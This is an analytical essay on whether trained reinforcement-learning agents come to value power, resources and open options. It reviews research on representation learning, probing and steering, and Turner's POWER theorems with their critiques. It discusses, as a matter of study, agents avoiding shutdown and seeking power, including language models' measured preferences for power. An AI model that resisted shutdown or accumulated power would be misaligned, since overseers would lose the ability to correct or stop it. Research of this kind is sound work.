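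Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on up to 200 tasks, including locomotion, manipulation, navigation and arcade games, with a written description of each task as part of the input. Besides learning values, their agent had to predict its next internal state, the next reward and whether the episode would end. It took 89 independent directions to account for 95% of the variation in the agent's internal features on a set of twelve control tasks, and 66 on a set of six. A comparison agent without the predictive encoder needed only 21 and 15. The agent with the predictive encoder also kept the tasks clearly separate in its internal features.

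An agent like this has not reduced its world to one number. Still, one of the 89 directions could be a general measure of power, and a direction that varies little could matter a great deal to the value estimate. We can learn more from the comparison about what kind of training would produce such a measure. An agent that only has to predict reward can discard anything that doesn't help with that, while an agent that must also predict what happens next has to keep the details that distinguish an open town from a shut one.

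Theorists of multi-task learning often assume that tasks share a few factors, but not necessarily just one. *Provable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers tasks with the same dynamics but different rewards, and assumes that the rewards have low rank, meaning that each task's rewards are a mixture of a few common patterns. In the extreme case of a single pattern, every task rewards the same things, differing only in how much.

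### Forces against a single feature

Many multi-task agents have a shared network with a separate output, or head, for each task. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats this as one of two standard designs, along with a single head for all tasks. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that tasks get separate heads because their rewards differ, while how to read a situation and what actions do are common to all of them. In the coin example, separate heads would remove w₀. Each head would learn its own weight on coins, and the head for a new town would inherit no value. It might learn what a coin is worth more quickly, because the shared part of the network already recognises coins. How strongly the shared part pushes such agents towards simpler solutions is still unclear, and *Scalable Multi-Objective and Meta Reinforcement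 Learning via Gradient Estimation* (2025) leaves a deeper analysis to future work.

Designers can also push a network towards using similar weights for every task. *Asymptotic Behavior of Multi-Task Learning* (2026) analyses a common method in multi-task learning, which penalises each task's weights for differing from the average over all tasks. With the penalty at zero, the tasks are learned separately, while a very high penalty would force the coin agent to use one weight everywhere, including in towns where it has ample evidence that coins are useless.

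Task descriptions can work like the "shops shut" feature. A bare label for a new town gives the agent no information, because it has never seen that label. A sentence saying that the shops are closed could switch off the value of coins on the first visit, if the agent has learned what such sentences imply. *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Language-Encoded Gated Policy Networks* (2025) builds this kind of switching into the agent's design. Several policies see the same situation, and the task description determines how much weight each one gets. Such an agent could have a coin-collecting policy that is active only in some tasks.

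Spare capacity also works against sharing, though less than one might expect. The coin agent had enough weights to learn every town separately, and gradient descent still put most of the value on the shared one. The result would change if each town had more features of its own, such as its bridge, its market hall and its dialect, each combined with coins. With k towns and j such features in each, the shared weight is k/(k + j). With nine towns and nine local features in each, the value carried over to a new town is 0.5 instead of 0.9.

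Resources can also do harm. When the value of a coin varies from town to town, the shared weight is the sum of these values divided by one more than the number of towns. Suppose a coin is worth 1 in nine towns and −1 in six others, where thieves attack anyone who carries money. The shared weight is then 3/16, or about 0.19. With nine towns of each kind, it is 0. Tasks in which resources are useless shrink the shared weight only by adding to the number of tasks, while tasks in which resources are harmful also subtract from the sum and can cancel it entirely.

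### From coins to power

Everything so far concerns one resource, but a general measure of power would have to cover many, such as coins, keys and open doors. The same argument applies with resources in place of towns. Suppose the agent has one weight for coins, one for keys, and one for a feature that counts both. If a coin and a key are each worth 1, gradient descent from zero gives the common feature a weight of 2/3 and the other two 1/3 each. A new kind of object that activated the common feature would then start with a value of 2/3, before it had ever brought the agent any reward. With r resources, the common feature's weight is r/(r + 1).

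The argument is weakest in assuming that the network represents coins and keys as the same kind of thing, because it may well have no such concept. Coins are useful only when a shop is open and keys only when a door is locked, so a condition that the agent learns for one may not carry over to the other. The agent could also come to value an unfamiliar resource without learning when that resource is useful.

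No published experiment appears to have found a single feature that predicts return across different tasks, but researchers have hardly begun to look for one. Liu and colleagues knew of no earlier study of the internal structure of value networks that receive the task as an input, and their own study compared which weights the tasks used, not what those weights represented. Transfer between tasks is not enough to show that such a feature exists. Obando-Ceron and colleagues tried their agent on 28 tasks that it had not trained on, and its average normalised score rose from 0.13 at the start to 0.62 after 200,000 further steps of practice on each. The agent had carried over something from its earlier training, but in these tasks that could easily have been an ability to move without falling over.

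## Would a network represent resources and options at all?

The coin agent was given the number of coins as a feature. A network that sees only a picture of the road has to form that feature itself, and it can't learn to value something it doesn't represent. Resources such as coins are easy to count, but working out how many options the agent still has means searching through possible future events.

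### The natural abstraction hypothesis

In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), AI alignment researcher John Wentworth gives a general argument that networks will form many of the concepts people use. A gear consists of a huge number of moving atoms, but you need only its angle of rotation to predict the rest of the gearbox, because the other details get lost in noise before they affect anything far away. Wentworth hypothesizes that most physical systems have short summaries like this, that people's everyday concepts are such summaries, and that many kinds of learning system will arrive at roughly the same ones.

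A purse of coins fits this description well. The number of coins determines how many loaves its owner can buy, while the scratches on each coin affect nothing outside the purse.

In the main published critique, *Natural Abstractions* (2023), Chan, Lang and Jenner object that Wentworth's results concern amounts of information and leave out how a system encodes it. Their example is a scrambling function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to undo. The scrambled message contains all the information in the original, but nobody can use it. By the same reasoning, a network could contain full information about the number of coins in a form that its value estimate can't use.

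They also point out that the results depend on how you divide the world into variables. If two particles are always on the same side of a line, the position of one tells you something about the position of the other. If you instead describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, this shared information disappears, and physicists use both descriptions. Wentworth agreed with the point about encoding, but replied that physical space already provides a preferred way of dividing things up.

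By 2023 no one had proved that different systems learn the same concepts, and the experimental evidence was mixed. Image networks often form matching features, but Chan and colleagues cite a study in which networks with the same design, trained on the same data in the same order, learned different representations of a simple mathematical task.

Later theory addresses part of this. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions under which one agent's concepts must have a translation into another's, although the agents still have to find it. This doesn't settle whether training produces a given concept in the first place. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the learning theory of AI alignment, commented that a claim about what all minds learn has to account for the learning process, including how much data and computation a concept takes. Learning to represent coins takes little of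 either, while learning to represent options can take a great deal.

### Counting coins

Coins are visible and look much alike, so a network that can detect one can apply the same detector across the whole picture and add up the results. Their usefulness also grows roughly in proportion to their number, since three coins buy three loaves. A single weight on the total therefore predicts reward well, and training directly favors learning that weight.

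The network may still not represent the number of coins. If every journey ends after one loaf, the agent only needs to know whether it has at least one coin, so a feature that switches on at the first coin works as well as a count. Training should produce a more precise count only where the reward depends on it.

The category "resources" is much harder for a network to represent than "coins", because the appearance of coins, keys and charged batteries doesn't show what they have in common. The network has to group them by what they lead to, or by some accidental cue, such as a game displaying them all in the same bar at the edge of the screen.

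### Counting what could still happen

The picture doesn't show how many rooms an agent could still reach. The agent has to compute that number from the building's layout, the state of the locks, the time left and its own abilities. A ladder can help it reach more rooms only if it can climb, so if training teaches it to climb, the right number can change while the picture stays the same.

Suppose the agent must choose between two halls and can't come back. The left hall has four unlocked doors, each leading to a cupboard. The right hall has one unlocked door, which leads to a corridor with ten rooms. The agent can reach four places from the left hall and eleven from the right. If a loaf is equally likely to be in any of these fifteen places, the agent has a 27% chance of finding it from the left hall and a 73% chance from the right, but an agent that counts doors would choose the left.

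A network can estimate an agent's options with little computation by counting doors, measuring the open space around the agent or, in a board game, counting legal moves. In most buildings a room with more doors leads to more places, so the number of doors predicts reward quite well, and a network that has learned to use it would gain little from doing the search.

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*. They trained small transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, to work out which points had a path between them in random maps of points and links. A transformer with L layers can follow paths of up to 3ᴸ steps, so two layers can follow nine. After training on maps of 20 points, the two-layer model was almost perfect on new maps of the same kind. But it got nearly every map wrong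 when the points formed two separate chains of ten, although no path in these maps was longer than nine steps.

Ye and colleagues analysed a simplified transformer to find out why. Its weights split into a part that follows links from point to point and a part that counts each point's links and guesses that two points with many links are connected to each other. Training strengthens the first part if most of the training paths are short enough for the model to follow, and the second if too many are longer. Their task involved neither reward nor options, but the number of links at a point corresponds to the number of doors in a room. If the result carries over, an agent in a large world, where most paths are too long for it to follow, would tend to learn to count links instead of following them.

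A network can also learn to find a route without shortcuts of this kind. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to find the next step towards a goal on maps where those shortcuts didn't work. According to their analysis, the network stores for each point the set of points reachable from it, and every layer enlarges these sets. This is close to a representation of options. However, training took 883 million examples for maps of at most 41 points, and the task got harder to learn as the maps grew, even for networks with more parameters. Training also directly favoured computing these sets, because the network couldn't find the goal without them.

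Most agents have a weaker reason to represent how many options they have. An agent that always wants the same loaf of bread needs to know whether it can reach the shop, but not how many other places it could go. Counting options helps mainly when the agent's goal varies, or when it learns late what it will need.

A trained network is therefore much more likely to represent how many coins it has than how many options it has. When it does seem to value options, it will often be valuing doors, space or legal moves instead. Any leftover value would then also be for those features, so an agent might prefer the hall with four cupboards even after learning its way around other buildings.

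### Ranking situations by power

Even an agent that could search perfectly would have trouble summarizing its options in one number. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) examines when an observer who knows nothing about an agent's goals can judge that one situation gives the agent more power than another. He treats power as the range of outcomes, or of probability distributions over outcomes, that the agent can bring about, and assumes that the agent always chooses what is best for it on average.

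Some sets of options are easy to compare. Two coins allow everything one coin allows, because the agent can throw one away, so an agent with any goal does at least as well with two. Counting outcomes also works if the agent can bring about each one with certainty. An agent with unknown goals is then at least as likely to choose a set of eleven outcomes as a set of four.

The problem arises when the agent can only change the probabilities of outcomes. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and two kinds of power, adapted from Tarsney's proof. The first lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others, for a probability of 0.25. If the agent is easy to please, with nine outcomes worth 1 and one worth 0, the first power gives it an expected value of 1 and the second gives it 0.92.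 If it is hard to please, with one outcome worth 1 and nine worth 0, the first power gives it 0.11 and the second gives it 0.25.

Neither power is greater for agents in general. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations can reliably predict which one an agent with unknown goals will choose. The main exception is a situation that gives the agent a real chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such a situation is attractive whatever the agent's goals are. He adds that money, energy and computing power count as power for every goal only if we idealise a good deal.

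Tarsney writes about rational choice, and a network in training differs from his observer because its tasks come with particular goals. It could well learn a feature that ranks situations by their usefulness for those tasks, but the ranking would depend on the tasks. A network trained on games that it loses only through one rare disaster would learn to value the power to rule things out, and a network trained on treasure hunts would learn to value the power to make one thing more likely. Each feature might look like a general measure of power until the network moved to the other kind of game. POWER has the same limitation, since it depends on which reward functions the researcher includes.

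### Reading a concept and using it

Researchers usually look for a concept in a network by training a probe, a small model that predicts something, such as the number of coins, from the network's internal activity. If the probe works on new cases, that activity contains the information, but the network may not be using it. Suppose an agent's value estimate is a weighted sum of two internally represented quantities, the number of coins and the distance to the shop, with weights of 0 and −0.1. A probe could read off the number of coins perfectly, even though that number has no effect on the estimate. Probes can succeed especially easily in the early layers, which still contain most of the information in the input image.

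To find out whether a network uses a concept, researchers have to change the network's internal representation of it without changing the environment. In the coin example, they would set the internal number of coins to three while the agent has none. If the value estimate rises by about the worth of three coins, or the agent heads for the shop, the network is using that quantity. They should also try random changes of the same size, because any large disturbance can change what an agent does.

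The direction a probe finds for a concept isn't always a good one for steering, which means adding a fixed pattern to a language model's activity while it runs. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares the best probing directions with a simple steering direction, the difference between the model's average activity on two contrasting sets of examples. The probing directions were only loosely aligned with the simple one, with a cosine between 0.25 and 0.46, where 1 would mean identical directions. They could also be pushed only 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard before causing the same level of side effects. Multiplying these two numbers, as the paper's first-order formula does, gives the probing directions roughly a third to two thirds of the simple direction's effect. A weak result from steering along a probe's direction therefore doesn't show that the model ignores the concept.

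### Power and money inside language models

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of written outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. From the choices they calculated a score for how much each model favours each of 500 outcomes. Probes could then predict these scores from the internal activity of the models tested this way, so some part of that activity carries information about how much a model favours an outcome. In larger models, the probes did almost as well as the scores themselves at predicting the model's choices.

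Some of their results concern instrumental value. In 20 small scenarios, the starting states differed in how likely they were to lead to a good or a bad ending. Larger models' ratings of the starting states better fitted a value function based on the endings, but the fit disappeared when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic. The models' ratings of goods also rose logarithmically with quantity, so going from 10 to 20 units added as much as going from 1 to 2. One might expect ratings of a resource to follow such a curve, although the goods here were things like human lives.

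The evidence on power is less direct. Mazeika and colleagues labelled each outcome by how much power it would give an AI, and compared the labels with the models' ratings. Models of all sizes moderately favoured non-coercive power, and larger models increasingly disfavoured coercive power. These are correlations with the models' stated choices, and they would look the same if a model rated every outcome separately and had no concept of power.

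Steering studies do intervene, but on different concepts from the one that the argument about learned value depends on. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) includes a "wealth-seeking inclination" defined by two instructions. One tells the model to answer as someone who puts accumulating wealth and resources first, and the other as someone who cares more about altruism. The two instructions differ in attitude, and that difference needn't track the amount of money held, which is all that the coin agent's value estimate requires.

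*Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) uses a direction for "power-seeking inclination", with GPT-4 scoring the model's answers from 1 to 10. An answer that scored 8 praised the user's plan to rule the world as inspiring and suggested economic policies to reduce poverty. The direction may have pushed the model towards wanting power, or just towards agreeing with the user.

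Steering is also unreliable in general. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tried seven types of prompt to construct steering directions. All seven worked on average, but the effect varied greatly between inputs and was often the opposite of what they intended. The seven prompt types also often produced different directions for the same behaviour. They conclude that steering is unreliable when a network has no coherent direction for the behaviour. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) likewise urges caution about tying a high-level behaviour to one direction.

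### Concepts in reinforcement-learning agents

Agents trained by reward are closer to the coin collector, and two recent studies changed their concepts directly. *Escaping Local Views* (2026) examines teams of agents in a combat game whose networks have slots that each learn to stand for a concept. One slot followed a particular enemy unit. Its activity fell as the enemy moved away, rose when the enemy came close, and dropped sharply when the enemy died. In a separate test on a team that otherwise won every game, forcing one of three other slots off cut the win rate to between 0% and 10%, and forcing one fully on cut it to between 30% and 70%, with ten games per setting. The team clearly depends on those slots, but the lower win rate doesn't show what they stand for, because breaking almost any necessary part of a network would make the team lose.

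An intervention is more informative when it produces a specific change that the researchers predicted. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that moves boxes around a grid. They trained probes to read from the agent's activity what it was going to do at each square, then added the probes' patterns to that activity to make the agent represent a different route. The agent's internal plan changed, and so did its behaviour over whole episodes. This is good evidence that the agent uses the representations the probes found.

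So a network trained only by reward can represent events that haven't happened yet, and use those representations to choose its actions. But the representation Bush and colleagues found was of the agent's plan, the one future it was about to bring about. An agent could have such a plan without representing any of the other routes open to it, which a count of its options would have to include.

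## Does a learned value function favour open options as an optimal one does?

An agent that represents its options, or a proxy for them such as the number of doors, still has to learn how valuable those options are. The best-known theorems on this subject concern optimal value, which assumes that the agent will make every later choice perfectly. Agents in training make mistakes, and their learning rules have biases, so they may value options more or less than a perfect agent would.

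### Power as average optimal value

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, responded to researchers who thought that machines would not seek power because they have never evolved a survival instinct. Their theory doesn't involve instincts. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and they measure it by asking how well an agent could do from a given state under many different reward functions:

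POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average, over reward functions R, of [V∗(s) − R(s)]

V∗(s) is the optimal value of state s under the reward function R. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the current state, because the agent cannot control it. The factor in front converts the discounted total into a reward per step, which keeps POWER finite as γ approaches 1.

Turner's blog post about the theory, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, gives a small example (an MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of an agent's surroundings). An agent can eat candy now, or wait and then choose between eating chocolate and hugging a friend. It stays with its choice forever. The reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. The best of n such numbers is n/(n + 1) on average, so an agent that has chosen candy has a POWER of 1/2, and an agent that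 has waited has a POWER of 2/3. If the agent cares a lot about the future, waiting is optimal for two-thirds of reward functions, because two of the three final states can be reached only by waiting. If it cares only about the next step, waiting is optimal for half of them.

POWER measures what an agent could do, so an optimal agent doesn't hoard it. The agent that waits has more POWER than it would have had after eating the candy, and it gives up the extra POWER when it takes the chocolate. Turner compares this to consumers, who earn money to spend it.

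### What the theorems prove

Suppose an agent can take a left path that leads to one final outcome or a right path that leads to two. There are six ways to assign the rewards 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes. The left path is best in two of them and the right path in four. For any three rewards, whenever the left path is best, swapping its reward with one on the right makes the right path best, so the left path can't be best in more than half of the assignments.

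Turner and colleagues generalise this argument. They define an option as a way of dividing the agent's future time among states, and call it useful if some reward function makes it strictly the best. One state has at least as many options as another if, after swapping the names of some pairs of states, every useful option available from the second is also available from the first. The first state then has at least as much POWER for most reward functions, at any discount rate. "Most" means that, for any starting distribution over reward functions, at least as many of the versions made by swapping state names favour the first state as favour the second.

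A similar result covers the agent's choice of action. Suppose two actions lead to separate regions, each reachable only through its own action, and one region contains a copy of the other's options. Entering the larger region is then optimal for at least as many rearrangements as entering the smaller one. These conditions are hard to meet because the two regions have to match step by step. They are easier to meet when the agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, because then only the situations it can end up in matter.

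The shutdown result comes from this last case. Shutdown is usually a single state that the agent can't leave, while staying on lets it reach many other states where it could settle, so the optimal policy avoids shutdown for most reward functions. In Pac-Man, death leads to one "game over" screen, while survival leads to thousands of other possible endings. Avoiding the ghosts is therefore optimal for most reward functions, although few of them resemble the game's score.

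The theorems cover optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. They also don't imply that moving towards more options is always optimal. In one example, one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet the second is optimal for two thirds of reward functions and the first for only one third. The same numbers can arise when a traveller chooses between a direct road to two of three towns and a longer road through a hub to all three. The hub has more POWER, but for two thirds of goals the best town is on the direct road.

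Options also matter less when the agent can turn back. Turner and colleagues prove that if two states can each reach the other in one step, their POWER differs by at most (1 − γ) times the range of possible rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ at 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01. An agent that cares about the distant future therefore has little reason to avoid a state with few immediate options if it can go back in one step.

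### When an extra option lowers value

The optimal value of a room is the value of its best door. If you add a door that is better than the others, the value goes up. If you add a worse one, the agent ignores it and the value stays the same. An extra option can therefore never lower optimal value, provided that ignoring it costs nothing and nobody reacts to the agent's having it. (A shopkeeper who knows that the agent has three coins may ask for all three.)

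Unlike optimal value, on-policy value can be lower when more options are open. Suppose an agent has to choose between two rooms and can't come back. Room A has one door, worth 6 points. Room B has three doors, worth 6, 0 and 10 points. The optimal values of the rooms are 6 and 10. An agent that picks doors at random gets 6 points in room A and 5.33 on average in room B, so it prefers room A. Its estimates are correct, because it would score less on average in room B.

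The on-policy value of a room is the average value of its doors, weighted by how often the agent takes each one. A new door lowers the average if it is worth less than the others and the agent sometimes takes it. The preference for room A disappears quickly as the agent improves. If the agent takes the best door nine times in ten and otherwise picks at random, room B is worth 9.53. Room A is the better choice only if the agent picks at random more than six times in seven.

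Worthless options, however, lower a state's value for any agent that still makes mistakes. Suppose room C has one door worth 6 and nine doors worth 0. Its optimal value is 6, the same as room A's. The agent that picks at random one time in ten gets only 5.46, so it would give up about half a point to have the worthless doors removed. Sarsa took the longer route away from the cliff edge for the same reason.

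Turner and colleagues recognise the problem in an appendix. There is a policy under which you buy the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that you have the power to win the lottery. They describe an environment with an astronomical number of actions. The left side has two final outcomes, each reached by half of the actions. The right side has three, but two of them can each be reached by only one specific action. If the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent that knows everything has a POWER of 3/4 on the right and 2/3 on the left. An agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly never find those two actions, so it has only one outcome on the right and does better on the left. Turner and colleagues therefore also define a version of POWER that uses the best policy the agent knows instead of the optimal one.

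An agent's skill also affects what it learns about options. Suppose it trains in buildings where each door leads to a prize worth a random number between 0 and 1, and it sees the prizes on entering a room. An agent that always takes the best prize gets 0.5 on average from a room with one door and 0.91 from a room with ten, so it learns to value rooms with more doors. An agent that picks blindly averages 0.5 in any room, so it learns that the number of doors makes no difference. An agent that takes the best prize half the time and picks blindly otherwise averages 0.70 in a room with ten doors, so it learns a preference half as strong as the first agent's.

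So an agent learns to value options, at least in this way, only as far as it can use them. That learned value can then remain when the options no longer help. If the skilled agent enters a building where every prize is worth 0.5, it still expects 0.91 from a room with ten doors, and it will give up as much as 0.41 points to get into one.

### How learning rules change the value of spare options

Several common learning rules add value to a spare option or take value away from it, whether or not the agent can use it. If a room has ten doors, each worth exactly 6 points, then nine of them are spare and the optimal value of the room is 6.

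Q-learning estimates the value of an action as the reward plus γ times the highest estimate among the actions that come next. If the estimates contain random errors, the highest one is usually too high, because an action is more likely to have the highest estimate when its error is positive. With independent, normally distributed errors, the average overestimate is 0.56 standard deviations for two equal options, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. If the standard deviation is 1 point, the agent on average values the room with ten doors at 7.54 points and would give up 1.54 points to enter it instead of room A. Some researchers suggest that people like having choices because they overestimate in the same way.

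The effect is strongest where the options make the least difference. In room B, the door worth 10 is so far ahead of the others that errors of this size hardly ever change which estimate is highest, and the overestimate is about 0.001. The effect also shrinks with experience, and the overestimate for ten doors falls to 0.15 if the agent averages its results over 100 visits to each door. Shared weights reduce it too, because errors that raise all ten estimates together don't favour any of them. A correlation of 0.75 between the errors halves the overestimate.

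On a long journey, however, the overestimates can add up. If every room has ten equally good doors with fresh errors and γ is 0.9, the total approaches ten times the overestimate for one room. A common remedy is to keep two independent sets of estimates and use one to choose the door and the other to value it. When the doors are equally good, this removes the overestimate on average.

An entropy bonus has a similar effect by design. Entropy measures how unpredictable the agent's choice is, and designers often reward it so that the agent keeps trying different actions. An agent that chooses equally among n doors has an entropy of ln n. With a bonus weight of 0.2, ten equal doors add 0.2 ln 10, or 0.46 points, and the agent values the room at 6.46. In general, if the doors are worth q₁, q₂ and so on, and the weight is α, the value of the room is

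V = α ln(e^(q₁/α) + e^(q₂/α) + …)

Every extra door raises this value, but a much worse door raises it very little. With a weight of 0.2, a second door worth 0.2 points less than the first adds 0.06, and one worth a point less adds about 0.001.

More training doesn't remove this preference, because the bonus is part of what the agent is maximising. The bonus can also accumulate. Suppose an agent can wander around a square where it always has ten equally good directions. With γ at 0.9, the bonuses for wandering forever are worth 4.6 points, so the agent won't go into a shop for a loaf worth 1 if buying it ends the journey. Some agents with an entropy bonus don't behave like this, because their training methods use the bonus only when adjusting the policy and leave it out of the rewards, so the value estimate doesn't include it.

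Both rules count actions rather than outcomes, so ten doors into the same cupboard give the same entropy bonus as ten doors into ten different rooms.

Pessimistic offline training usually biases an agent against spare options. An offline agent learns from a fixed record of past behaviour, so it can't test whether an estimate is too high. Designers therefore often lower the estimates for actions that are rare in the record. Suppose the results of single visits have a standard deviation of 1, and the method subtracts 3/√m from a door's average result, where m is the number of recorded visits. If the record contains 100 visits to room A, the agent values its one door at 5.7. If it also contains 100 visits to the room with ten equal doors, spread evenly among them, the penalty for each door is 0.95. Picking the highest of the ten averages adds back about 0.49, so the agent values that room at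 5.54 and prefers room A.

The result depends on how pessimistic the method is. With 2/√m instead of 3/√m, the values are 5.85 for ten doors and 5.80 for one, so overestimation slightly outweighs the pessimism.

Pessimistic training favours situations that the recorded data covers well, which may or may not be those with resources and options. If the data comes from travellers who always kept a coin in reserve, it contains very little about having none. A pessimistic agent may then keep its last coin even where coins are useless, because it has learned low value estimates for every situation without one.

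The table compares the rooms under each rule, using the same numbers. The offline row assumes the stronger penalty and 100 recorded visits to each room, spread evenly over the doors.

| How the agent estimates value | One door worth 6 | Ten doors worth 6 each | Doors worth 6, 0 and 10 | What more experience does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal value | 6 | 6 | 10 | Nothing |
| On-policy value, doors picked at random | 6 | 6 | 5.33 | Moves it towards optimal value if the agent's choices improve |
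| Highest of several noisy estimates | 6 | 7.54 | 10.00 | Shrinks the overestimate |
| Entropy bonus with weight 0.2 | 6 | 6.46 | 10.00 | Nothing, as long as the bonus stays |
| Pessimistic offline training | 5.70 | 5.54 | 9.48 | Shrinks the penalty if the record grows |

The noisy maximum and the entropy bonus give values noticeably different from the optimal ones only in the room with ten equal doors, where the choice of door does not affect the reward. An experiment that offers an agent ten equally good doors may therefore detect a side effect of the learning rule, even if the agent has not learned from earlier tasks that options are useful.

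### From optimal agents to trained ones

Turner and Tadepalli drop the requirement that the agent be optimal in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). They consider any procedure that makes a choice based on some setting, such as a reward function. The procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if, whenever it favours the first set, rearranging the setting makes it favour the second. If there are n different ways to do this, the procedure favours the second set under at least n times as many settings as it favours the first.

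In their version of Pac-Man, the player can die, reach a cherry or reach an apple. A procedure that picks the outcome with the highest reward is retargetable. So is one that picks at random, under which the player survives two times in three whatever the rewards are. A third procedure has a setting from 1 to 6, and the player dies only if it is set to 1. This procedure doesn't use rewards, but the player still survives under most settings. A procedure that always chooses death isn't retargetable, because changing its setting never changes the outcome.

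They apply the same test to a simple learner in *Montezuma's Revenge*. The learner tries the five possible first moves, sometimes at random, and learns which has the highest reward. One of the moves is down the ladder, and at least four times as many arrangements of the rewards lead the learner to one of the other four moves as lead it down the ladder.

Whether a learner keeps its options open depends on which rewards the procedure responds to. Suppose the agent will die unless it goes down the ladder. A learner that responds only to the rewards for first moves will usually choose another move and die. A learner that responds to the rewards for where it ends up will usually go down, because it can reach more places by staying alive. The theorem applies to both learners, but only the second keeps its options open in the sense that people worry about.

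Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, define the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions under which the agent's behaviour in training would have been optimal. They assume that the agent learns one of these goals at random. The agent then enters a new situation where it can either shut down or carry on, and from which it can't return to any state it visited in training.

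Rewards in the new situation had no effect on training, so swapping them always gives another goal compatible with training. If a goal makes shutdown optimal, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state to which the agent can keep returning makes carrying on optimal, because the agent collects the higher reward again and again. With n such states, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that favour one choice over the other make avoiding shutdown optimal, which is 90% for nine states. More states qualify as γ gets closer to 1. The proof also requires finitely many states and actions, and rewards that are never negative.

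The weakest assumption is that the agent's goal is drawn at random from all those compatible with its training. Suppose the coin agent, after training in open towns, lands on an island it has never seen and finds a coin there. Among the compatible goals, those that favour the place with the coin are no more common than those that avoid it. But an agent with shared weights will value that coin at about 0.9, because it has learned to value coins elsewhere. Krakovna and Kramar illustrate their goal set with CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin somewhere else, their agent ignored it and ran to the end. A randomly drawn goal would seldom produce such orderly behaviour.

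Their conclusion may still hold for a different reason. In many tasks, reward stops when the agent does, so the agent can learn to assign high value to whatever features are associated with continuing. That would also lead it to avoid shutdown in new situations. But in a game that ends as soon as the agent succeeds, reward comes just before the end, so the agent has much less reason to learn that endings are bad.

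In May 2023, Turner added a note to the top of his post on the original theory, calling the post "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He objects that it gives an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do. The theorems treat the reward function as a goal that the agent pursues perfectly, whereas in training, reward changes the network's weights, and the resulting network may not pursue reward at all. He adds that his later paper with Tadepalli treats reward functions more realistically. His objection doesn't affect the mathematics, including the definition of POWER, but it means that you can't get from "most reward functions make this optimal" to "most trained agents will do this" without an account of how training shapes the agent.

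### Thorstad's objections and the replies

Thorstad first set out his objections in a working paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), and in 2026 he developed three of them against the theorems of Turner and colleagues. All three concern whether the theorems support the fear that AI systems will disempower humanity, but two also affect whether the theorems apply to learned value functions.

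Thorstad's first objection is that the theorems are about avoiding shutdown, which isn't the same as seizing control. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal policies will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but they don't prove it. Thorstad points out that an agent seeks power in their sense if it puts itself in a better position to achieve its goals, and those goals might be to help people or save the whales. He also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering humanity might close off options, since it could leave fewer agents to interact with.

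The second objection is an example he calls Dreamland, which replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states that the agent can move between but never leave, and where it only counts sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so by the theorem most reward functions make it optimal to go there. Either this is right, and designers can make agents harmless by building them a Dreamland, or sophisticated agents would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same. In the second case, he argues, you can't conclude much from counting states in the original shutdown example either.

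Which of these is right for a trained agent depends on how it computes value. If its rewards for 1,000 sheep-counting states are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, the best state is worth 0.999 on average, against 0.5 for a single shutdown state. If the agent instead values the states by features that are the same for all of them, they all have the same value, and 1,000 of them are worth no more than one. The counting argument assumes that the values of different states can vary separately, so for an agent that learns from features, it applies only to outcomes that the agent represents as different. An entropy bonus would still favour Dreamland, because it counts the available moves.

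Thorstad's third objection is to the swapping itself. An agent that values shutdown most will shut down, even if most rearrangements of its values would make it carry on. The rearrangements matter only if it could easily have ended up with one of them. He compares this to his own choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. There are many ways to harm her and few ways to help, but this doesn't make it likely that he could have had values that favour harm. Agents that learn their values in reasonably well-chosen environments aren't choosing at random either.

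Krakovna and Kramar wrote before this version of the objection appeared, but they answer part of it by counting only goals that fit the agent's training. They still choose at random among those goals, so the objection applies again to every new situation. Turner and colleagues had similarly conceded that not all rearrangements are equally likely, because designers usually try to specify good reward functions. They replied that it may still be hard to specify a reward function that doesn't give the agent an incentive to seek power in harmful ways.

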